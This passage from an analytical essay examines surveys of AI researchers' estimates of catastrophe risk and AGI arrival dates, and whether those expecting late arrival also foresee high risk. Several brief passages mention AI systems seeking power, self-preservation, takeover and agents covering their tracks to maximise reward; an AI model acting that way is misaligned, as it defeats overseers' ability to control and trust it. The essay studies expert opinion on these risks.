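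Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the extinction questions as mostly consistent, and close to those on HLMI. That is fair for the medians, but the average changes from 9% to 16% depending on the question format, so it can't be a precise measure of what researchers believe.

How much the answers changed between rounds also depends on the question. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances hardly moved (15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023). Over the same period, respondents' combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. It is consistent for them to expect HLMI much sooner without being more worried about its long-run effects, because none of the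 risk questions asked in both rounds has a deadline.

### Lower figures from similar researchers

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey that asked the five-outcome question to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that ESPAI drew on in 2016 and 2022. Among the 373 people who answered, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, less than half of ESPAI's figure. The other medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for good on balance, 16% for neutral and 10% for bad on balance. The five medians add up to only 75% because each was calculated separately.

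The definition may be one reason for the lower figure. Most respondents considered machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Such machines are less capable than ESPAI's HLMI. But Zhang and colleagues gave ESPAI's definition to a group they recontacted from the 2016 survey, and the two groups' overall scores for how good or bad the effects would be did not differ significantly. This doesn't settle whether the definition mattered, because the recontacted group was small and the score combines all five outcomes.

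ESPAI's median was 5% both three years before and about three years after the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The lower median in between is more simply explained by an unstable figure than by researchers becoming less worried and then changing their minds again, though that may have happened. If many people answer 1%, 2% or 5%, the median can move between these numbers when a modest share change their answers. In both surveys, the typical researcher considered the worst outcome unlikely but did not rule it out.

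In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked people who published at computational linguistics conferences whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They did not ask for a probability. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Only about 5% of the target population took part (327 of 6,323 people).

"Plausible" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so a researcher who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably agree or disagree. The question is also broader than ESPAI's, because humanity could recover from a nuclear war, but narrower in that it covers only harm caused by the decisions of AI systems. If respondents used "plausible" for risks of about 10% and above, the 36% is close to the 41% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. If they used it for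 anything above 1%, the language researchers were much less worried than ESPAI's respondents.

Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 poll that asked 216 computer science professors only about their general outlook. It found that 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were somewhat or extremely pessimistic. The optimistic share is close to the 68% of ESPAI respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Nearly half of that 68% still saw at least a 5% chance of the worst outcomes.

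### What researchers worry about most

Researchers at University College London (UCL) reached an apparently opposite conclusion by asking an open question. O'Donovan and colleagues included "What worries you most about AI?" in their survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, which Grace criticised for its 4% response rate. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Karanam reports these results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

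| Concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth in the full list, but its position depends partly on how the team divided the answers. The team could have put an answer about losing control of advanced AI under alignment and control, advanced AI or disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories make up 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use. The percentages in the full list add up to about 137%, so some answers must have counted in more than one category, and the true combined share is probably somewhat lower. Karanam acknowledges that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk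 by name.

Even 10% is a small minority, and many answers to the open question were explicitly about concerns other than extinction. One respondent in the malicious-use category worried about what people do with far more "stupid" AI, not about a rogue superintelligence. The UCL results are good evidence that extinction is not the main concern of most AI researchers.

Researchers who all give a 5% chance of extinction could still all answer the UCL question with "misinformation", because they may be certain that AI is already spreading it and know people it has affected. The UCL question was also open, so it recorded only what came to mind first, while a question about extinction makes everybody consider it. The UCL answers therefore don't show that most researchers consider extinction very unlikely, and the 3.4% is a poor estimate of how many take the risk seriously. ESPAI's 5% is likewise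 weak evidence of how high extinction ranks among their concerns.

ESPAI's results show both patterns. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh for "extreme" concern. In a separate question, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. ESPAI respondents would probably have answered the UCL team's questions much as the people it surveyed did.

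In November 2026, Sandle reported a majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI. By comparison, when respondents to the 2023 ESPAI were asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate and 38% a faster one. Researchers may have become more cautious since then, but a difference in wording or in the people surveyed could also produce a gap of this size.

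A researcher's support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may want to slow down because they consider that far too high when everyone's life is at stake. Another researcher may put it at 20% and oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to take the lead. Others may want more time for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as job losses.

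In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It describes a "real risk" that AI's abilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control it, but doesn't estimate the probability. Because a petition records only the people who agree, it can't show what share of the companies' researchers hold this view.

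### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 ESPAI questionnaire and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody will build HLMI, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He thought it would be better to fund careful analysis of each risk and benefit.

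The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven answered the survey and later regretted it. Van Erven objected that the questions invite speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist, and that such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent harms already happening.

Dietterich is right that a conditional answer misleads when a headline drops the condition. But only one of the four questions assumes HLMI, and it produced the lowest mean and the smallest share of answers at 10% or more, so excluding it would leave higher figures. If assuming HLMI made respondents more alarmed, something else about the question must have more than offset that effect.

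The results also complicate van Erven's objection. Of the three extinction questions, the one that names a cause, human inability to control AI, had the highest average. Simply adding a mechanism would therefore probably not have lowered the estimates, and may have raised them. A detailed account of every step might have lowered them. Good Judgment's superforecasters, for example, arrived at a lower figure when they estimated Carlsmith's six premises one by one than when they estimated all six at once. Van Erven's objection still holds in a different form, because respondents who imagined different machines, dates and routes to disaster were estimating different things, and averaging their answers doesn't produce one well-defined forecast.

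Grace answered that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should cover this, though not to the exclusion of everything else. In the FAQ, Grace adds that people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. The survey can refute the claim even if the individual estimates are poor. This is a convincing defence of asking the question, but it only supports using the answers as evidence that many researchers are unsure AI is safe, not as evidence that the risk is 5%.

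Other critics thought the wrong people had answered. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that Grace and colleagues had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply, leaving more junior researchers and people keen to be heard. Senior researchers did reply less often, but this seems to have had little effect on the risk figures. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. The share was 56% among those with at least 10,000 citations and 48% among those with twenty or more years in their field.

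Some researchers also suspected the survey's funders, several of whom have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. If those links had mainly attracted worried people, respondents with little interest in the subject would probably have given lower answers. AI Impacts checked the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Few people dropped out partway through the survey, and Grace calculates that even if the least worried 5% of respondents had left before the extinction questions and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped them, the corrected median would still be 5%.

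These checks cover people who started the survey. Dietterich read the questions and refused to take part because of them, and the survey can't show how many others did the same. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a way to say why. Of the tens of thousands of people contacted, twelve did so, and two of them mentioned the consequences they feared from such research. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how common that motive is.

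### What a researcher means by "5%"

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer. Few could have done so in a short survey that covered many other subjects. Someone who has never worked out the risk of extinction may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and might have written 1% or 0.01% just as readily.

An experiment with college graduates makes this worry more serious. Karger and colleagues asked some participants for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the ordinary way. They first showed others examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were almost six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5%, or 1 in 20, into 1 in 20 million.

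The lower answers were not necessarily the sincere ones. The examples of very rare events may have helped people express a belief that AI is extremely unlikely to destroy humanity. But they may also have suggested that the right answer is very small, and people with no firm opinion would be easy to influence. Karger and colleagues changed both the examples and the answer format, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The result does show that many participants had no stable estimate of the risk.

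Grace gives several reasons for doubting that AI researchers would change their answers so much. AI researchers work with numbers more than most college graduates do. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole percentage would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. At least half of Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave 2% or less, which shows that researchers are willing to use numbers below 5%. Grace also asks what the higher answers would mean if 5% stood for a tiny risk, since it is hard to believe that people who wrote 10% or 50% all meant a negligible one.

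Grace's last argument is that people who have thought about AI risk, and have presumably come across other small probabilities, don't give lower answers. Respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought had a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since people may think about AI risk because they are already worried. (Grace and colleagues also print a table in which 71% of the first group gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%. It conflicts with another of their tables, which gives people who had thought more a median of only 5% for the same outcome.)

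The mean is much less sensitive to this problem than the median. If everyone who gave AI advances less than a 10% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment meant zero, the median would fall to zero, but the mean would still be about 11%. Those respondents made up 53% of the total and contributed at most 5.3 points to the mean of 16.2%. But the mean depends on the high answers, which may be no more considered than the low ones, since some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea.

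ESPAI's 5% is therefore best read as a rough expression of doubt. It can't reliably distinguish a true belief of 2% from one of 10%, since changes in year, format or wording produced differences that large. The most secure finding is that, on every version of the question, more than a third of the researchers put the chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction at 10% or more.

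## Whether the same researchers expect late arrival and high risk

ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI and its median risk of 5% each summarise a whole group's answers to a separate question. They don't show how many researchers both expect human-level AI around mid-century and see a 5% chance that it ends in disaster, and such people may be rare. Only comparing each person's two answers can show who holds both views.

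### Two medians and the people behind them

Suppose six researchers each give a median arrival year and a risk of catastrophe. The table shows two ways they could have answered.

| Researcher | Arrival year | Risk, first version | Risk, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 40% | 1% |
| B | 2035 | 20% | 2% |
| C | 2044 | 6% | 4% |
| D | 2050 | 4% | 6% |
| E | 2070 | 2% | 20% |
| F | 2100 | 1% | 40% |

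In both versions the median year is 2047 and the median risk is 5%. But in the first version nobody who expects AGI after 2047 puts the risk above 5%, and in the second all three of them do. A reader who sees only the medians therefore can't tell whether the researchers who expect AGI later also put the risk higher.

When half of a group gives a late date and half gives a high risk, anywhere from zero to 50% of the group may do both. ESPAI's published figures narrow that range a little. Among respondents whom the survey team asked for a year, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, so at least half of them said 2043 or later. Of all respondents, 58% gave HLMI at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents must belong to both groups, give or take sampling error. If dates and risks were unrelated, about 29% would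 belong to both.

So some AI researchers certainly combine a date at least twenty years away with a risk of at least 5%. We can't be sure that any combine such a date with a risk of at least 10%, because only 38% gave an extremely bad outcome that high a chance, and all of them could be people who expect HLMI before 2043.

The survey data could show whether the same researchers expect late arrival and high risk. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to every respondent's anonymised answers. Of the 2,778 participants, 1,714 gave usable dates for HLMI and 2,704 estimated its effects, so at least 1,640 did both. But neither that page nor the paper by Grace and colleagues tabulates the dates against the risks, and nobody else appears to have published such a table.

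Anyone who correlates HLMI dates with risk estimates in ESPAI will have to analyze its two question formats separately, because the gap between their dates would obscure any real link between date and risk. The best risk question to use would be the one about HLMI's long-run effects. A late date does not automatically lower the answer to that question, so the correlation would show whether people who expect HLMI later also think it less dangerous.

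The closest thing so far to a cross-tabulation is a comparison between regions. Grace and colleagues found that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, also gave a higher median risk of extinction or disempowerment (10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America). This is weak evidence that researchers who expect HLMI sooner are more worried, because the regions did not differ in their median for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, and a difference between regions may not hold among the individuals within them.

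### Dates and risks among AI safety leaders

One recent survey lets readers compare each respondent's predicted arrival date with their risk estimate. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk work, gave both estimates and agreed to share them. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times ESPAI's usual median. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

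Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. Those roles include a lot of manual work, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone.

The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, meaning that people who gave later dates tended to give lower risks. Differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to just above zero, so even its direction is slightly uncertain.

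The middle half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. If so, people who gave a date five years later would, on average, have given a risk about eight percentage points lower. That difference is small compared with the spread of the risk estimates, the middle half of which ran from 14% to 50%.

About a quarter of respondents (27%) gave a median date after 2035. Since nobody in the survey put the risk below 5%, these respondents all combined a relatively late date with a risk that most people would find alarming. But the latest date anyone gave was 2045. Hardly anyone in the survey had a long timeline by the standards of ten years ago, and the results can't show what people who expect AGI in 2060 or 2080 think about the risk.

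The respondents' worry is unsurprising, because the organisers invited people for their work on existential risk. Critics of the survey added that the guest list overrepresented one cluster of opinion within the field. They also pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to go into AI safety, and that researchers who care mainly about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would not attend such an event.

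Selection can distort the correlation as well as the averages. If people join this field because they expect AGI soon or because they think it extremely dangerous, someone who expects it late has little reason to join unless they also see a very high risk. The members who expect AGI late would then be unusually worried, which would hide part of any tendency for later dates to go with lower risk estimates. The correlation among AI researchers in general could therefore be more strongly negative than −0.25.

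The dates respondents expect may matter more for their priorities. Those who expected dates up to 2032 leaned towards spending more of the field's resources on the danger of AI taking over by itself, while those who expected later dates leaned clearly towards spending less.

### How much of the disagreement about risk comes from dates

If worry about AI depended mainly on dates, people who disagree about the risk should also disagree about when AGI will arrive. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is a good test because it included both a more worried group and one with low risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The tournament closed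 on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release.

Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the answers about dates, and Grace and colleagues cite those about extinction.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction risk divided by chance of AGI by 2100 | 0.5% | 3.4% |

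The superforecasters thought AGI would probably arrive this century, and most of them expected it after 2050. They still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 in 250. They combined long timelines with low risk, which shows that people can expect AGI without having a high P(doom).

The experts' risk estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', but their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 was only 1.2 times as high. Differences in expected arrival dates could explain more of the risk gap than this suggests, because a late arrival leaves little time for harm before 2100. If only arrivals before 2050 counted, the experts' chance of AGI would be 2.2 times the superforecasters', and they would still rate AGI about three and a half times as dangerous.

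These ratios are rough because they divide one group median by another, and only five AI experts and about thirty superforecasters answered the question about AGI. That question counted AGI as having arrived once the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that it had. In a survey after the tournament, the institute defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of that by 2070 was 13%, lower than their tournament estimate for 2050. The AI experts' median was 20%. The superforecasters' timelines were long under both definitions, but how long depended heavily on the wording.

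The institute followed this up with the adversarial collaboration mentioned earlier, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in 2024, reports the results. The institute recruited 22 people, divided into a worried group of AI specialists and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. The median probability given for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group.

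Yet both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then was 88% in the worried group and 90% among the sceptics. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability of powerful AI gives about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics, a roughly 170-fold difference. Even if the sceptics expected such AI several decades later than the worried group, though still by 2100, the delay could hardly explain so large a gap.

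When the institute asked about the next thousand years, the two groups' estimates were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics' figure is 250 times their estimate for 2100, partly because the question covered a longer period and partly because it included major falls in population and very low reported well-being, which could happen without an existential catastrophe. The medians don't show how much each change contributed to the increase.

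Still, many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could go badly wrong in the long run. They doubted that this would happen within decades of AI becoming powerful, in part because they expected society to change slowly and have time to respond. A person can therefore expect powerful AI this century and see substantial danger after 2100, yet look like an optimist to someone who knows only their tiny P(doom) for 2100.

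The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two camps closer. One of the best they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. If the worried group were worried mainly because it expected AI sooner, a few years of evidence about the speed of progress should narrow the gap by more than that. But the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is among researchers.

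### What else separates the worried from the unworried

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience to find which beliefs go with worry about AI risk. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and roughly ten were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

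The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Respondents in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that people may be unable to control. They expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

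Field also reports "timelines", but these are the dates by which respondents would like someone to build AGI, not the dates by which they expect it. In the statement closest to a forecast, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Agreement had a correlation of 0.33 with the belief that others overstate the catastrophic risks, so one answer accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. The true link between dates and worry may be weaker, because the statement combines a date with a judgement about whether to worry, and someone who expects AGI in 2070 but thinks it urgent would disagree with the statement.

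Although 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least about a fifth agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes caused by weaker AI, or they may tend to agree with questionnaire statements.

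Respondents who were more familiar with the arguments for AI risk also tended to worry more. One such argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to survive and seek resources. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that others overstate the risks (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (−0.30).

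Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. That is possible, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety. The safety researchers in the sample, most of them from a single fellowship programme, knew the terms and were very worried, so even a few of them could produce part of the correlation. In a small experiment within the survey, Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, three of which warned about dangerous technology. Opinions barely changed, which counts against the idea that information alone changes minds.

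Grace and colleagues found that ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher risks, but also a higher median probability of an extremely good outcome from HLMI (15%, compared with 10% among those who had thought less). People who think more about advanced AI may come to expect larger effects in both directions, or people who expect large effects may think about it more. Grace and colleagues did not publish the two groups' HLMI timelines, so it is unclear whether those who had thought more also expected HLMI sooner.

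### Where named researchers stand

Some researchers have stated both an expected date and a level of concern, and the table below sorts them into four groups. "Early" means they expected human-level or similarly powerful AI within about twenty years of making the statement. "High risk" means a probability of about 10% or more, or an equally grave warning in words. The years shown are when the statements were made.

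| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), Amodei (2026), Christiano (2026) | Hinton (2015), Russell (2019), Karnofsky (2021), Carlsmith (2022) |
| Low risk | Kurzweil (2018) | Brooks (2018) |

Yudkowsky and Soares belong in the group that expects early arrival and high risk, based on *The Problem*, a joint statement with colleagues at their institute (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They write that they would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They also believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction.

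Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much less pessimistic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it, but he rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. Grey and Segerie list his P(doom) as 10–25%.

Carlsmith is the best-documented case of a researcher who combines a late arrival date with a substantial risk. He put the chance of dangerous systems by 2070 at 65%, which implies a 50% chance by the early 2050s if the yearly rate is constant. His estimate of the total risk had risen above 10% by 2022.

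The views of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, are less clear. In 2021 he gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and a 67% chance by 2100. Grey and Segerie list his P(doom) as 50% but don't say when he gave that figure or what it assumes. If it was his risk by 2100, and he still held the 2021 dates, he must have thought transformative AI would have about a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived this century. But the figure could equally be a conditional estimate, or one from years later, when his dates may have changed. Most published lists of P(doom) figures have the same problem, because they rarely give an arrival date with the risk.

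Researchers who expect AGI soon and consider it safe are harder to find. For the book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford asked leading AI researchers by what year they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, and only two let him publish their answers under their names. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. Kurzweil acknowledges dangers but is broadly optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, and Brooks has long dismissed fears that machines will turn on people. Neither gave a probability of catastrophe.

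The table includes people with each combination of views, but it doesn't show how common each combination is, because researchers with strong opinions are more likely to publish them. Someone with a median of 2060 and a P(doom) of 3% has little reason to write an essay about those views.

### How four researchers changed their views

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, was pessimistic about human-level AI and expected it to arrive late. The *New Yorker* reported that year that he told Bostrom he expected it no sooner than 2070 and was in the "hopeless" camp. He said he worried that political systems would use the technology to terrorise people. Such misuse may fall short of an existential catastrophe, and Hinton didn't campaign against it at the time.

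In May 2023, Hinton left Google and told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Within days he suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. His main worry was now that machines would take control.

Hinton has since given several figures for the risk. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because only the first has a deadline and because Hinton, as he explained in 2024, usually quotes 10–20% to take account of other people's opinions. A P(doom) can therefore mean either someone's own estimate or that estimate adjusted for the views of colleagues who disagree.

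Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, changed his mind at about the same time. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that it could arrive within two decades or even a few years, and that the shorter timelines worried him most because they left little time to prepare. That summer he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. He has since moved much of his research to AI safety.

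Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, was worried about AI when he still thought AGI was decades away. The argument about dangerous AI that ESPAI shows its respondents comes from an essay he wrote in 2014. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he gave a timeline of about eighty years, which he noted was more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. In 2024 he, Hinton, Bengio and others warned in *Science* that AI might surpass people in many critical areas within that decade or the next. His timeline may have shortened without much change in his view of the danger, but the joint paper doesn't give his own median, and he seldom gives a probability of catastrophe.

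Paul Christiano's views are the best documented because he has repeatedly given numbers. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of a star's energy, so his median was after 2040. He estimated the risk once somebody builds powerful AI at 46%, given earlier as about 50%. Multiplying 15% by 46% gives about 7%, a rough upper limit on the risk from such AI by 2030 if the 46% applied whenever such AI arrived.

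By September 2026, Christiano saw a greater risk than that over an even shorter period. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that he expected the yearly risk to grow, since the second and third years together would carry a risk of about 11.5% if the first passed safely. He described the figures as a rough way to communicate the size of the problem, not as the output of a precise model.

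In November, Paul Christiano said the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reported the first remark as an estimate of about 10%, which would mean that his estimate had more than doubled from 4% in two months. But someone who still believed 4% could have said the same thing, because 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%: it is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. The remark alone therefore doesn't show that he had become more worried, though he may well have.

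### Whether concern rose because dates moved closer

Christiano's estimate of near-term risk clearly rose in large part because he expects powerful AI sooner. His estimate of the risk if it is built may hardly have changed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano now thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, close to his 46% from 2023. The older figure did not assume full speed, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence.

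Christiano also gave a reason unrelated to timelines. He argued that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility. Such evidence should raise the conditional risk regardless of when AGI arrives. The total could still remain near 50% if something else, such as the wider attention AI safety now receives, had lowered it.

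The two causes are harder to separate for Hinton and Bengio, who changed their predicted dates for AGI and their level of public concern within the same few months, in response to the same systems. A chatbot that reasons unexpectedly well is evidence that AGI is closer, and it can also change a person's idea of what AGI will be like. Hinton, for example, came to think that digital minds might be a better form of intelligence than brains, because thousands of copies can instantly share what each one learns. This is a reason to consider AGI more dangerous whenever it arrives. A closer date also makes people more willing to speak out, even if their estimate of the risk stays the same.

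Researchers can worry about AGI without expecting it soon. Russell was writing about the danger when he thought AGI was most of a century away. Expecting it sooner doesn't necessarily make researchers more worried, either. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI respondents' estimated date for HLMI moved much closer, but their estimates of the long-run risk hardly rose.

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has watched the technology develop for as long as they have, but Field cites him as putting the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. LeCun argues that engineers will design advanced AI to have safe goals and will correct its faults as they build it, much as they did with aircraft. An earlier arrival date would give him little reason to change that argument unless it left engineers too little time for this work.

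## Whether AI that arrives later is less dangerous

A forecaster who puts AGI decades away can hold a high P(doom) only if they expect AGI to still be dangerous when it arrives. In the earlier example, Forecaster A gave a conditional risk of 30% for every arrival date, which produced a total risk of 24% by 2100. If A instead gave a risk of only 5% for AGI arriving after 2060, the total would be 16.5%.

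Few people have published separate risk estimates for different AI arrival dates. Eli Lifland did so in a LessWrong post from about 2022. He divided the future into five periods and, for each, estimated the chance that AGI arrives then and the chance of existential catastrophe if it does.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Risk if it arrives then | Percentage points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 |
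| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45 |

Lifland combined a long timeline (a median arrival year of about 2050) with a P(doom) of about 50%. Nearly three fifths of that risk came from AGI arriving after 2040. On these figures, the arrival date made little difference, since certainty that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030 would have raised his total only to 60%. Lowering his estimate of the risk from AGI arriving after 2060 from 45% to 10% would have had a larger effect, cutting the total to 37%.

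Lifland arrived at these numbers by asking how humanity might succeed. He gave a 10% chance that ordinary precautions turn out to be enough, and 20% that researchers solve alignment through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs. He gave another 20% to cases where they also need governments and companies to slow development down. He thought extra years would help most where success depends on technical work alone, and would make little difference if alignment is easy. He wasn't sure they would make a coordinated slowdown more likely, because the leading developers later on might not care about alignment at all. He called the exercise exploratory, and the even steps of five points look like an informed guess that AI arriving later is somewhat safer, but not by much.

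### Late because AI is hard, or late because people delayed it

A commenter on the post, who expected AGI much sooner than Lifland did, found it surprisingly hard to estimate the risk if AGI arrived late. For someone with long timelines, normal progress leads to AGI in 2042, but the commenter had to imagine what could have delayed it that long. Some of the possibilities were strange, such as a frightening accident in 2025 followed by a ban that lasted until North Korea built AGI fifteen years later. The commenter thought AGI would be more dangerous in that scenario than if it arrived in 2042 through normal progress, because AI would by then be cheaper to build and would improve faster once somebody started.

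Suppose two people agree that AGI arriving in 2045 would carry a 20% risk if it took that long because it was hard to build, and a 50% risk if a ban had delayed it and then collapsed. The first person expects AGI by 2030, so if it arrived in 2045, they would think there was a 75% chance that a ban had delayed it. Their overall risk estimate for AGI arriving in 2045 is therefore 42.5%. The second person expects AGI in the 2040s anyway, so they would put the chance that a ban had delayed it at only 25%, which gives an estimate of 27.5%. Their estimates differ by 15 percentage points even though they agree on the risk in each case.

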